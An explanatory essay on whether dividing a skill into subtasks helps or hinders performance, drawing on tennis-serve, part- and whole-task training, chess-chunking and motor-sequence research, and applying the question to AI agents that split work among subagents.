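# Does Breaking a Skill into Subtasks Help or Hinder Performance?

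## What is the objection to breaking a skill into steps?

The holistic-learning objection is the argument that people learn and hold some skills as wholes, so dividing them makes performance worse or harder. Decomposition means dividing a task into subtasks that people or machines learn, carry out or check separately. Coaches and music teachers rely on it in lessons, and factories and software teams rely on it at work. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now use it too, when they have one program plan a job and others do the pieces. Applied to AI, the objection is that a system that has learned to do a whole job gains nothing from having the job divided.

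Coaches routinely divide the tennis serve into parts. A right-handed player throws the ball up with the left hand (the toss) and hits it with the racket in the right. A beginner who tries both at once and misses may not know which part went wrong. To practise the toss alone, the player can try to land the ball in a hoop that the coach has laid on the court. Rainer Martens, in a coaching manual published by Human Kinetics, advises that a coach can "fairly easily" separate the toss from the swing, though not the swing from the follow-through. Roetert, Woods and colleagues (2019), in *Applying the concept of chunking to tennis*, give the same advice and suggest showing the whole stroke first, practising a part if necessary, and then returning to the whole.

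Dividing a skill into steps can lose the timing between them. In *Task Decomposition and the High Performance Junior Tennis Serve*, Reid, Elliott and Whiteside used 22 motion-capture cameras to track five nationally ranked boys aged about 13. Each boy hit ten successful serves at a target one metre square, and also tossed the ball as if to serve but without hitting it, a drill all five knew well from training. The ball peaked at an average of 311 cm in the drill and 288 cm in the real serve. It also spun faster in the drill, although coaches use the drill partly to reduce spin. The height of the peak seemed to vary more between tosses in the drill, but with five players that difference did not reach the strict threshold the researchers had set.

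So the boys were rehearsing a slightly different toss from the one they used when serving. Reid and colleagues did not test whether the drill harmed the boys' serves, since they did not compare players who had trained with it and players who had trained without it.

Researchers also disagree about why the toss changes. Renshaw, Davids and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Weaknesses of “Perceptual-Cognitive Training” and “Brain Training” Methods in Sport*, describe two accounts. In the first, the serve consists of two motor programmes (stored sets of movement commands) that run in sequence, one for the toss and backswing and one for the hit. Practising either part should then improve the whole serve. Renshaw and colleagues favour the second account, in which players continually adjust their movements to what they see, so removing the hit removes the purpose of the toss. Their evidence comes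 partly from international volleyball players, whose tosses varied considerably forwards and sideways but very little in height. The players seemed to be keeping the time between the ball's peak and the swing of the hand consistent. When servers tossed without hitting, the height became much less consistent.

### Practising, doing and checking

A coach who splits the serve in a lesson has divided the practice. In the match the player still serves in one go.

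Dividing the execution is different, because the performer then does the real task in separate pieces, or several performers each do one piece. *Modeling Parallelization and Flexibility Improvements in Skill Acquisition* (Taatgen, 2005) gives the example of instructions for making tea: fill the kettle, boil the water, put leaves in the pot, pour, wait. The list is good for learning, but anyone who keeps following it one line at a time will stand idle while the water boils, when they could be putting the leaves in the pot. Taatgen, who builds computer models of human skill, argues that a strict hierarchy of subtasks describes performance well in outline but badly in detail, because a model built that way keeps following its plan even when the plan no longer makes sense.

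People also divide work so that someone can check it. The tennis serve has such a checkpoint. *The Hidden Link in the Kinematic Chain*, a 2025 study of the tossing arm, says the serve is the only shot in tennis that a player can choose not to hit once the motion has begun. A player who dislikes the toss can let the ball drop and start again. In AI, this idea is called factored cognition. *Factored Cognition*, a guide from the non-profit research organisation Ought, defines it as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. This is meant to help people supervise the system. If it works in steps they can understand, they can correct the steps, but if it is trained only on final results, they can judge only the results.

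Breaking a task into steps can fail as a way of doing the task and still help people check the result. The course notes *AGISF Week 4*, written for students of AI safety, describe a system that summarises a book by summarising each page, then repeatedly summarising the summaries until one remains. Most of the results were good, but the method can miss the high-level plot, which no single page contains. A person judging the final summary can still save a lot of time by reading the chapter summaries instead of the whole book.

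Evidence about one way of dividing a task may not apply to another. If learners do better by practising the whole serve, that doesn't show whether two AI systems should share a programming job. Even if sharing slows the job down, catching errors may justify the delay.

### Language models, agents and contexts

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. It writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each new token depends on the text before it. The model's context is the text it can use while it works: the instructions, any documents the user has supplied, and whatever the model has written so far. A context has a maximum length, and the model can't use text outside it until a person or another program adds that text back.

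An agent is a language model that completes a task in several steps, using tools. The model writes a command, for instance to open a web page or run some code. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the context, and the model writes its next command based on the result. A subagent is an agent that receives part of a task from another agent, usually with its own context. *Common Strategies for Context Management* outlines an arrangement for developers in which a lead agent divides the work among subagents, and each returns a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The lead agent does not receive anything the summary leaves out. A hand-off is this passing of work between agents, including any information lost in the process.

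Developers accept that loss because long contexts also cause problems. Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in March 2026 that models tend to lose coherence on lengthy tasks as the context fills, and that some begin wrapping up early when the limit seems close. One remedy is to clear the context and start a new agent with a written note on the state of the work, though how well this works depends on the quality of the note.

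### The objection as a chain of claims

The holistic-learning objection is really several claims, and different evidence bears on each.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| People learn some skills better whole. | On those skills, learners who spend the same total time on parts do as well or better when everyone later performs the whole. |
| Once people have learned such a skill, it has no separable parts. | Practised performers can change one part, or carry it over to another skill, while the rest stays as it was. |
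| Attending to the parts disturbs them. | Skilled performers do as well when they attend to a step as when they attend to something else. |
| Trained AI models are alike in these respects. | Models that learn from intermediate steps outperform models that learn only from inputs and final outputs, or researchers find components inside a trained model that they can alter separately. |
| So dividing tasks for capable agents adds complexity without benefit. | The same capable model, on the same budget, does better work when someone divides the task, or work in which people catch more of the errors. |

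The claim about learning concerns only some skills, so one skill that people learn equally well in parts does not refute it. *The effect of practice schedule manipulation on the acquisition and retention* (2014), a thesis from the University of Limerick, compared four groups of adult beginners, sixty people in total. One group practised the tennis forehand and backhand whole, one practised them in parts, one used a mixture of the two, and one did not practise. All three practice groups improved by about the same amount. This is evidence against an advantage for whole practice in those two strokes, but the result may not apply to the serve, and a study with sixty people spread over four groups could have missed a modest difference.

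A skill learned whole can still have parts. Psychologists describe many practised sequences as made up of chunks, which are groups of movements that memory stores and retrieves as one unit. The performer may be unaware of where one chunk ends and the next begins.

The argument depends most on the step from people to machines, and nothing in tennis supports that step. We can't infer from a 13-year-old's toss how a computer model stores what it has learned. The argument also starts with how people practise and retain a skill but concludes with how agents should carry out a job. Even if every earlier claim were true, building software might still require many skills over many hours, with natural places to stop between them. The conclusion could also be true simply because a strong enough model can manage the whole job without help, which has nothing to do with holistic learning.

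Rajasekaran's account gives some support to both sides. His system for building applications had a planner, a generator that wrote the code one feature at a time, and an evaluator that tested it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, he dropped the feature-by-feature division because he expected the model to stay coherent without it. He kept the planner because the generator attempted less without one. The evaluator was still worth using, but only on work near the limit of what the model could do alone. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* draws the general lesson that the software around a model encodes assumptions about what the model cannot do, and that these go out of date as models improve. Dividing work still helped Opus 4.6 on some tasks. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, letting the model start subagents improved its results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure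 information on the web, by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs.

### The case for dividing

The classic argument for decomposition comes from *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), by the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon. It describes a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion tries on average. But if the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, averaging about fifty tries each, and open the safe in about five hundred.

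Taking the dials one at a time helps the burglar only because each dial clicks when it is right and stays right whatever happens to the others. The hoop on the tennis court gives a player similar feedback, but the toss may not be independent of the rest of the serve. A toss that is perfect on its own can be wrong once the racket is moving.

In Simon's other example, which concerns errors and interruptions, two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, make watches of a thousand parts. If Tempus has to put down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and makes the watch from ten of the larger units, so he loses only the unit in hand when he is interrupted. Suppose the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added. Tempus then completes about 44 watches in every million attempts, while Hora completes nine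 in ten of the units he starts. Hora has to assemble 111 units per watch, but Tempus loses about 20 times as much work at each interruption and needs about 20,000 times as many attempts to complete a watch as Hora needs to complete a unit. Multiplying 20 by 20,000 and dividing by 111 gives Simon's rough estimate that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to make a watch.

Hora could also hire assistants to build units at the same time, which would not help Tempus. And a unit that works can go into the next watch. Simon makes a similar point about problem solving, that someone who recognises an old problem inside a new one can go straight to the path that worked before. Improving one part may also make another more valuable. *The Role of Toss Zenith and Impact Height*, a 2025 study of junior tennis players, found that shoulder strength contributed more to serve speed when the players' execution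 was consistent. It recommends pairing strength training with drills for a consistent toss.

This depends on how strongly the parts affect one another. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room are nearly equal after a few hours, though the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at almost one temperature. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the other rooms only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the whole building.

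By this standard, dividing a skill should work when its parts are only weakly linked over the time the task takes. The toss in Reid and colleagues' study lasted about 0.8 seconds, and the swing had to fit that interval, so the two seem closely linked on that time scale. A player's serve and backhand are better candidates for separate practice. Martens gives coaches a rule close to Simon's reasoning, which is to practise a technique whole when it is simple and its parts are interdependent, and in parts when it is complex and its parts are independent. His chart puts only one technique in the category for pure part practice, because few sports techniques have parts that independent, and he recommends a combination of methods for many others.

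Simon concedes that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all imaginable systems, though he thinks they are common in nature. The philosopher Paul Cilliers calls even this "a little optimistic" in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's *The architecture of complexity*. He argues that the connections that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear, which makes their effects hard to predict in any general way. If Cilliers is right, a coach or a programmer cannot always tell from a list of the parts which links can safely be broken, and may have to try the task both whole and in parts.

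## Do people learn better by practising the parts or the whole?

In part-task training, people practise components of a task before, or instead of, practising all of it. In whole-task training, they practise the complete task from the start, possibly in an easier version. To compare the two, researchers usually train one group each way for about the same length of time and then have everyone perform the whole task. They measure transfer, the effect of practice on one task on later performance of another. Scores from the practice sessions are a poor measure of transfer because a learner who drills one easy component can score well on it without improving at the whole task.

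The argument for practising the parts is that people can attend to only so much at once. A beginner who can't yet steer learns little from steering, navigating and watching the traffic at the same time. According to Goettl and Shute (1996), in *Analysis of Part-Task Training Using the Backward-Transfer Technique*, most theories of skill also assume that complex skills consist of simpler ones plus strategies for organising them, and that nobody performs the whole well until the simpler skills are fluent. But they note that part-task training has frequently done worse than whole-task training.

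Practising the parts may fall short because it doesn't teach people strategies for organising them. Goettl and Shute describe a 1983 experiment by Salthouse and Prill, who trained people to judge where trajectories would intersect and then tested them on the component judgements. The better performers were about as good at the components as the weaker ones, but they ran through the sequence of judgements repeatedly, while the weaker performers ran through it once. Practising the components separately would not have taught people to repeat the sequence.

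### Three ways to divide a task

In a 1985 review of research on vehicle control and similar tasks, Wightman and Lintern distinguished three ways of making part-tasks, which they called segmentation, fractionation and simplification.

Segmentation divides a task by time or place. Wightman (1983), in *Part-Task Training Strategies in Simulated Carrier Landing Final Approach Training*, tested it on people learning to land on an aircraft carrier in a simulator. They practised the last 2,000 feet of the approach, then the last 4,000, then the last 6,000. On the full approach they did better than people who had done an equivalent amount of practice on full approaches. This may be because a pilot has the least room for error just before touchdown, and short approaches give more practice at that stage. Or the benefit may come from working backwards (backward chaining), because each new segment leads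 into one the learner can already fly. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Trainees with good motor skills soon overcame the disadvantage of whole-task training, but those with poor motor skills did not.

Fractionation separates actions that the performer does at the same time. A driving instructor uses it by having a pupil practise with the clutch alone and then with the gear lever alone. A tennis coach uses it by having a player toss the ball without hitting it.

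Simplification keeps all the parts but makes the task easier, for example by slowing the pace or reducing the number of targets. Wightman also tested this, starting some trainees with a short lag between the controls and the aircraft's response and lengthening it in stages. On average it made no difference, and trainees with poor motor skills did worst when they learned this way. Practising an easier version may teach habits that don't suit the full task. Wightman and Lintern counted simplification as part-task training, but it is also whole-task training, because the learner practises an easier version of the complete task. How a reviewer classifies these studies can therefore change the conclusion about part-task training.

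### Complexity and organisation

Naylor and Briggs (1963) proposed deciding whether to divide a task by its complexity, which is roughly how much it demands of the learner, and its organisation, which is how strongly its parts depend on one another. They predicted that people would learn a highly organised task better as a whole, however complex it was. If the parts were independent, part-task training would become the better method as complexity rose.

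Changing gear is fairly simple but highly organised, because pressing the clutch is useful only in time with the lever. Flying an aircraft by hand is both organised and complex, and under the rule it should still be practised whole, even though a beginner may find that overwhelming. Laying a table has independent parts but is so simple that a learner gains nothing from dividing it. Threading an industrial sewing machine is better suited to practice in parts, because it divides easily into independent steps. *A Review of the Literature on Part-Task and Whole-Task Training* (Teague, Gittelman and Park, 1994) describes a study by Nettelbeck and Kirby of workers with mild intellectual disabilities, for whom the threading was demanding. Those who practised the steps separately learned faster and performed better.

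Naylor and Briggs tested the rule with eight groups of learners, one for each combination of high or low complexity, high or low organisation, and part or whole training. The learners had to predict events in a series in which the probability of each event depended on what came before. The results fitted the rule, which also fits Simon's reasoning about nearly decomposable systems.

Later tests gave the hypothesis less support. According to Teague and colleagues, Stammers complained in 1980 that few researchers had tested it, that some of those who had got contrary results, and that nobody had properly defined high and low organisation. The last complaint is the most damaging, because if researchers judge how organised a task is only after seeing which method worked better, no result can count against the hypothesis. Teague and colleagues also cite four studies from the late 1980s, including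 the carrier-landing experiment, in which part practice worked better on tasks that seemed both difficult and organised.

They put more weight on where the divisions fall. The psychologist Dennis Holding argued in 1965 that parts should be "small wholes", complete units that make sense by themselves. In a 1990 experiment by Holding and Ash, people who learned a keyboard piece in three segments of eight notes did better than people who practised all 24 notes together. Notes in a melody depend on one another, and a run of eight keeps most of those links intact, whereas practising each hand separately in a two-handed piece would cut a link at every beat.

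### What the pooled studies found

Fontana, Furtado and colleagues (2009), in *Whole And Part Practice*, tested the advice in motor learning textbooks, some of which comes straight from Naylor and Briggs. They used a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of separate studies. They found 44 articles, but only 20 gave enough information to calculate an effect size. On average, the results supported the textbooks. However, several of the analyses included too few studies, so this is weak support for a rule that coaches and teachers have learned for decades.

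Plott, McDermott and colleagues (2014) did a second meta-analysis for the US Army, mainly of cognitive skills. *Understanding the Impact of Training on Performance* covers 22 studies of part-task training and 65 comparisons, none of them with schoolchildren or elderly people. It uses two measures. The transfer ratio is the part-task group's performance on the final task divided by the comparison group's, so a ratio of 0.87 means the part-task group did 13% worse. Hedges' g is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations, and is negative when the part-task group did worse. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

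| Training or circumstances | Transfer ratio | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|
| Part-task training, all comparisons | 0.87 | −0.06 |
| Parts that people perform at the same time | 0.71 | −0.35 |
| More difficult tasks | 0.83 | −0.10 |
| Less difficult tasks | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| Novices | 0.84 | −0.25 |
| Experienced learners | 0.84 | −0.93 |
| Variable-priority training | 1.27 | +0.74 |

The overall disadvantage is not well established. It is 13% on one measure and close to zero on the other, g. The two differ partly because the researchers could calculate g for only 35 of the 65 comparisons. They also treated several results from the same study as independent, which makes the averages look more certain than they are.

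The timing of the parts made a clearer difference. When people performed the parts one after another in the final task, part-task training neither helped nor hurt performance. When they had to perform the parts at the same time, those who had practised them separately did 29% worse. Plott and colleagues explain this by timesharing, the skill of dividing attention between things that happen together. A soldier who has practised walking across country and reading a navigation device separately has had no practice in doing both at once.

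Variable-priority training avoids this problem. Learners do the whole task throughout, but the trainer asks them to concentrate on one aspect for a while and then on another. Its ratio of 1.27 is the best in the table.

The figures for experience give some support to the holistic-learning objection. Measured by Hedges' g, experienced learners lost much more from part practice than novices did, but the transfer ratios were identical, and Plott and colleagues call the evidence modest. Part practice also put learners at a greater disadvantage on easier tasks. Both results fit cognitive load theory, which holds that learners have limited mental capacity and that a task can use up what they need for learning. Dividing the task frees some of that capacity. Learners who already find the task manageable benefit less from this, but they still miss practice in putting the parts together.

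No theory explains very well why part-task training did harm when an instructor was present (a ratio of 0.85) but seemed to help when no instructor was there (1.11). Plott and colleagues speculate that instructors' comments may have conflicted with the computer's feedback. Other features of a course can apparently matter as much as how it divides the task.

Parts can also run at the same time without affecting each other much. In *Transferring from the Simulator to a Live Robotic Environment*, McDermott, Carolan and colleagues (2013) had 39 volunteers learn to drive a small robot through a model city by remote control while spotting scale-model vehicles and classifying them as friendly, enemy or neutral. Driving and spotting compete for attention, but they don't need the fine coordination of a clutch and a gear lever. The volunteers learned in a simulator, some practising the parts, some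 the whole task and some both, and drove the real robot a week later.

Each method brought between 70% and 80% of learners up to the required standard, so part practice did no obvious harm. One group also practised the three parts separately on the real robot before combining them. This group had fewer collisions than the others and spent 46% less time on average with the real robot. However, it had an extra stage of training, and each group had only nine or ten people. Based on the learning curves, McDermott and colleagues think the extra training time probably does not fully explain the results, but a larger experiment would need to confirm this.

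### Space Fortress

Space Fortress is a video game that psychologists developed for research on complex skills. The player has to control a ship, deal with mines and collect bonuses, often all at once, so the evidence about timesharing suggests that the game should be poorly suited to part practice.

*The Training of Complex Task Performance* (Fabiani, Buckley and colleagues, 1989) compared three ways of teaching the game to 33 people. One group spent part of the training time on a series of subtasks chosen to build up the elements of the best strategy. A second group always played the whole game, with instructions and feedback that emphasised different components, an early form of variable-priority training. The third group simply practised the game.

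The people who had practised subtasks scored highest, followed by those who had trained with shifting emphasis and then those who had simply played. When Fabiani and colleagues had the players perform a battery of other tasks during the game, the shifting-emphasis group had the advantage, because the extra tasks disrupted their play least. This was probably because they had practised moving their attention around within a busy game, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

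So the best method depended on the trainer's goal. Practising the subtasks is better for someone who wants to score well at Space Fortress, while playing the whole game and shifting emphasis is probably better for someone who will have to do something else at the same time, such as answer the telephone. Each group had about eleven people, so neither recommendation is certain.

In another study of the game, *Adaptive and Part-Whole Training in the Acquisition of a Complex Perceptual-Motor Skill* (1989), some players practised essential subtasks before the whole game, and Goettl and Shute report that this worked better than whole-task training. The learners in both studies went on to play the whole game during training, so they had a chance to put the parts together. This may explain why their results differ from the 29% disadvantage in the meta-analysis. McDermott and colleagues say the large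 losses came from pure part-task training, in which learners never practise simultaneous parts together before the final test. The Space Fortress researchers also chose their subtasks by carefully analysing the game, which most coaches don't have time to do.

### Finding the parts that matter

Goettl and Shute looked for a way to tell which parts of a skill are worth drilling. They used an aerial slalom on a desktop flight simulator, in which the player had three minutes to steer through as many gates as possible. They identified 19 component tasks. In the simplest, the player levelled the plane after it had tilted. Others involved changing height or heading, flying through a single gate, or finding a gate using a radar map.

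The participants were 80 adults recruited through temporary employment agencies, none of whom had flown the simulator before. Everyone tried the slalom briefly. Then half practised it for the rest of the day while the other half practised its components for the same total time. On the second day everyone flew the slalom. On the easier courses, those who had practised the whole task got through an average of 16.4 gates per trial, compared with 12.8 for those who had practised the parts.

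To express how much the part practice had been worth, Goettl and Shute used this formula:

Percentage transfer = 100 × (P − W₁) / (W₂ − W₁)

P is the part-trained group's score when they move to the whole task. W₁ is the whole-trained group's score at the start of their training, and W₂ is their score in the later test. Transfer is zero if P equals W₁, meaning part practice was useless, and 100% if P equals W₂, meaning it was as good as whole practice. Using scores from early in the test on the easier courses, P was 10.13 gates, W₁ was 4.71 and W₂ was 14.07. A day spent on the components therefore produced a gain of 5.42 gates over W₁, compared with 9.36 for a day spent on the slalom, which is a transfer of 58%.

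On the third day the researchers had everyone perform the components. They reasoned that if people who had flown only the slalom did well on a component, the slalom must exercise that skill. They call this backward transfer. The slalom-trained group scored 88% on flying through single gates, compared with 69% for the part-trained group during their own training. They also scored higher on rolling the plane to a set angle, with 62% compared with 42%. But on levelling the plane, and on changing height and heading, they did no better than the part-trained group had on the first day. Much of the part-task training had apparently gone into skills that slalom practice did little to develop.

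A second experiment, which 119 people completed, tested a shorter list. One group practised the slalom. Another practised mainly flying through single gates. A third practised changing height and heading, and finding gates on the radar map. The next day all three groups flew the slalom for four half-hour blocks. In the first block the slalom group were more accurate on the easier courses than the other two groups combined. By the second block, the single-gate group had caught up. Their average accuracy was 73%, compared with 67% for the slalom group and 57% for the group that had practised height, heading and the map. After that the differences faded, as everyone was now practising the whole task.

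Practising the right parts was thus about as good as practising the whole, but only after learners had half an hour to put the parts together. That delay would matter a great deal to someone who has to land a real aeroplane at the first attempt. The result also applies only to accuracy on the easier courses. The researchers found no reliable difference between the training methods in speed, or on the difficult courses. Failing to find a difference between groups of about 40 people doesn't prove that the methods are equal.

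The most useful part was also the one most like the whole. To fly through a single gate, a player has to judge the angle and control the plane's tilt and direction together, as in the slalom, so in Holding's terms a single gate is a small whole. Goettl and Shute class the single-gate tasks as segmentation and the other components as fractionation. They caution that the experiment can't show that segmentation is better in general, since they chose the single-gate tasks for their high backward transfer. They also needed a group training on the whole slalom to discover which parts were worth practising, and a coach faced with a new skill has no such group.

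In the first experiment, part practice hurt people with weaker spatial ability, although Goettl and Shute had expected it to help them because the whole task might be overwhelming. On the difficult courses, these people flew through 37% of the gates after part practice and 50% after whole practice. The method made no reliable difference to people with stronger spatial ability. Wightman had found the opposite in the carrier-landing experiment, where people with weaker motor skills had the most to gain from practising in segments. Goettl and Shute think weaker learners are more sensitive to wasted practice. The disadvantage did not reappear in their second experiment, after they had dropped many of the less relevant parts. These results suggest that giving a struggling pupil smaller pieces, as teachers often do, can make things worse if they are the wrong pieces.

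### Easier wholes first

Some course designers start with the whole skill and use part practice sparingly. The best-known version of this approach is the four-component instructional design model (4C/ID), which the educational researcher Jeroen van Merriënboer developed in the 1990s. *Implementing the four-component instructional design model in professional development programs* (2025) systematically reviews how trainers have used it.

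The first component is a series of complete, realistic tasks that start easy and become harder. At each level of difficulty, the teacher gives a lot of help and then gradually withdraws it. A learner might first study a finished solution, then complete a partial one, then do the task alone. The second component is background theory for the aspects that need judgement. The third is step-by-step instruction for the routine aspects, which the teacher gives while the learner works. The fourth is part-task practice, but only for routine aspects that must become automatic and that the complete tasks don't repeat often enough. Learners should still meet the routine within the whole task before they drill it.

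A nursing course on this pattern might have students admit a healthy patient for a minor operation, from greeting to paperwork, before they meet a patient with several illnesses. The students might drill drug-dose arithmetic separately, because they need to do it quickly and accurately, and a few admissions wouldn't give them enough practice.

Researchers disagree about when learners should first see the whole task. Goettl and Shute describe a theory by the psychologist John Anderson, in which seeing the whole task early gives learners a framework for the skills they build later. Schneider and Detweiler argued instead that people benefit most from the whole task once their component skills are stable, and a 1990 experiment by Carlson, Khoo and Elliot supported this view. Showing learners the whole task briefly before they practise the parts would partly satisfy both views. Goettl and Shute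 did this in both experiments, so their results for part practice may be better than those of a course that keeps the whole task until the end.

Meta-analyses support 4C/ID less directly than they first appear to. The 2025 review gives an average effect of 0.76 standard deviations, but this compares the same people before and after a course, and one would expect improvement from almost any reasonable course. The review also cites *The four-component instructional design model (4C/ID)* (Costa, Miranda and Melo, 2022), an earlier meta-analysis that found better performance in every field it covered. Studies that do have a comparison group may compare 4C/ID with something other than part practice. In *Comparing the Lecture-Based Learning With the Four-Component Instructional Design (4C/ID) Model*, for instance, the comparison group of emergency doctors and nurses in Islamabad had lectures on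 how to obtain a patient's consent. An advantage over lectures could come from doing the task rather than hearing about it, so it wouldn't show whether people learn better by practising the parts or the whole.

Plott and colleagues offer better evidence for some of the ingredients. Scaffolding, help that the trainer gradually removes, improved later performance by 58% over practice with less help or none, though only eight studies had tested it. Across 31 studies, learners also gained about 30% from "training wheels", meaning worked examples or software that locks the features a beginner might misuse. That benefit disappeared when people moved on to a more complex task than the one they had trained on. Raising the difficulty of a task in fixed steps, regardless of how the learner was doing, made later performance 23% worse. Raising it in response to the learner's progress worked much better.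 These results support easing people into a complete task as long as someone monitors their progress, but they don't show that this approach beats well-chosen part practice.

### Learning a task and doing it

Nearly all these experiments ended with one person performing the whole task, so they don't show whether one person should do all of it. McDermott and colleagues mention that military teams sometimes divide the robot job between one operator who drives and sends pictures of suspicious vehicles and another who identifies them. Their volunteers each did the driving, spotting and identifying alone, so we can't tell from the experiment whether two people would have missed fewer targets.

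The main reason that part practice fails wouldn't apply to such a pair, because neither operator has to drive and identify at the same time, so neither needs the timesharing skill that separate practice leaves out. They might instead lose information in the hand-off, if a picture left out what the driver had noticed a moment earlier. A comparison of training methods doesn't measure that loss.

Most of the learners were also beginners, with hours or days of practice. Researchers have used sequences of finger movements to study the separate question of how people store a skill in memory once they have practised it thoroughly.

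## Does a practised skill still have parts?

A pianist may learn a piece one line at a time, but when she plays it from memory a year later, practice may have joined the lines so completely that no division remains. Even if divisions remain, she may be unable to use the parts separately, for example by starting in the middle or changing one line without disrupting the next.

These claims need different evidence. How someone built a skill matters to a teacher planning lessons, but a coach who wants to correct a player's toss without changing the swing cares more about whether the skill's parts are usable.

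### How pauses reveal chunks

People usually say a long telephone number in groups, with a short pause before each group. Psychologists use similar pauses to find groups, or chunks, in movement. A participant learns a sequence of key presses and performs it as fast as possible while a computer records the intervals between presses. The intervals within a chunk are short because the person has retrieved those presses from memory together. Retrieving the next chunk takes extra time, so a long interval suggests a boundary between chunks. If a long interval shrinks with practice until it is like its neighbours, the two chunks have probably merged.

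Long intervals can have other causes. Pressing the same key twice is slow because the finger has to come up before it can go down again, whereas a neighbouring finger can start moving early. Researchers therefore have to measure how long each movement takes by itself. People also get faster overall as they practise, so researchers who counted every interval above, say, 300 milliseconds as a boundary would find fewer chunks in the third week even if the person still divided the sequence in the same places.

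### Chunks in chess

The founding study of chunks in expertise, *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), tested a chess master, a strong amateur (a "class A" player) and a beginner. Each player looked at a position from a real game for five seconds and then tried to set it up on an empty board. The middle-game positions had 24 to 26 pieces and the endgames 12 to 15.

| Average on the first attempt | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
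|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces placed correctly, middle game | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Pieces placed correctly, endgame | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Pieces in the first chunk, middle game | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Chunks recalled, middle game | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared. All three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions, so the master did not simply have a better memory. Later experiments have generally found that strong players keep a small advantage on random boards, perhaps because a few pieces fall into familiar patterns by chance.

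Chase and Simon's explanation was that everyone's short-term memory holds only a few items, but that for a master one item can be a whole group of pieces, such as a castled king with the pawns in front of it. They used pauses to find these groups. To decide how long a pause had to be to mark a boundary between groups, they filmed the players copying a position that stayed in view and noted when they looked back at it. The interval between placing two pieces was seldom more than two seconds if players didn't look back, and averaged about three if they did. Chase and Simon therefore treated a pause of more than two seconds as a boundary in the memory test too.

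The groups they found this way were meaningful in chess. Pieces that a player put down within two seconds of each other often defended one another, stood on neighbouring squares or shared a type and colour. Pieces separated by longer pauses had most of these relations about as often as expected by chance. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were one of three familiar kinds: pawn chains, castled kings and clusters of same-coloured pieces.

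The master recalled about two more chunks than the others, which did not fit the theory. If short-term memory has the same limit for everyone, he should have recalled larger chunks but no more of them. Chase and Simon suggested that he might have organised the chunks into some larger structure, or used his knowledge of chess to work out where some pieces ought to be. If he did have a larger structure, he was remembering something about the position as a whole as well as its parts.

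Three players are too few to support a general theory. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* (Gong, Ericsson and Moxley, 2015) tested 25 rated players and 25 people who could not correctly describe how a knight or a pawn moves. Instead of relying on pauses to identify chunks, the researchers counted a group of pieces as a chunk if the person recalled them consecutively on two separate attempts. On positions from real games, players' chunks differed from non-players' on almost every measure, and better players' largest chunks tended to be bigger.

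The two ways of finding chunks did not always give the same result. One participant recalled the same six pieces together on both attempts, which made them a single chunk, but the two-second rule split them into three because he hesitated before a rook and a king. There is good evidence that chess players remember positions in chunks, but it is less certain exactly where any one chunk ends.

### Teaching people where to divide a sequence

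Chase and Simon had no control over how their players had learned chess. In *The effect of instruction on motor skill learning*, Popp, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) tested whether taught divisions last. They chose the divisions themselves and tracked them through three weeks of practice.

On the first day, 32 people drilled chunks of two or three finger presses, each named by a letter. From the second day they combined the chunks, four at a time, into seven sequences of 11 presses. By the fourth day they could recall the sequences with 93% accuracy. They then practised the full sequences for about an hour a day for another ten days, and no longer saw the letters.

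Popp and colleagues divided some sequences well and others badly. A good division kept easy runs of neighbouring fingers together and put the boundaries at slow movements, such as pressing the same key twice, so the person could recall the next chunk while the finger was coming up anyway. A bad division cut through the easy runs. Everyone learned three sequences with good divisions and three with bad ones. The sequences divided well for half the participants were divided badly for the other half, so the difficulty of the movements could not explain a difference between good and bad divisions.

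The bad divisions slowed people down in the first two weeks of practice, but in the last four days the difference in speed was no longer reliable. By then people had moved further from the bad divisions than from the good ones. Even so, in the third week they still divided the sequences they had learned with bad divisions more like the bad pattern than like the good one. For the last four days half the participants could read the presses off a screen, and their pauses still fell at the old boundaries, so the effort of remembering the sequence can't fully explain the pauses.

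To track the chunks, the researchers used a statistical model that allowed for the mechanical difficulty of each movement and for people's general improvement. An 11-press sequence has ten gaps, each of which may be a boundary between chunks, so it can be divided in about a thousand ways. For every attempt, the model estimated how likely each division was. The researchers had taught three boundaries per sequence. People started with more than three, added others on the third day, and then gradually merged chunks. After three weeks they still averaged 2.9 boundaries. By then the pattern was changing very little from day to day, so more practice would probably have changed it only slowly.

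People were faster at the sequences they performed in fewer chunks, which fits the holistic-learning objection. The model estimated the chunks separately from overall speed, so this isn't just a result of fast performers having short pauses. But the researchers did not control how many chunks people used. Merging chunks may have made people faster, or people may have merged chunks most readily in the sequences they already found easy.

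Eight other people learned the same sequences whole, without chunk training, and made the same total number of presses. They still divided the sequences, starting with small chunks, gradually merging them, and finishing with about as many boundaries as everyone else. So a skill can have parts even if nobody taught it in parts. On the first day, these eight people's chunks were closer to the bad pattern than to the good one, but they improved with practice.

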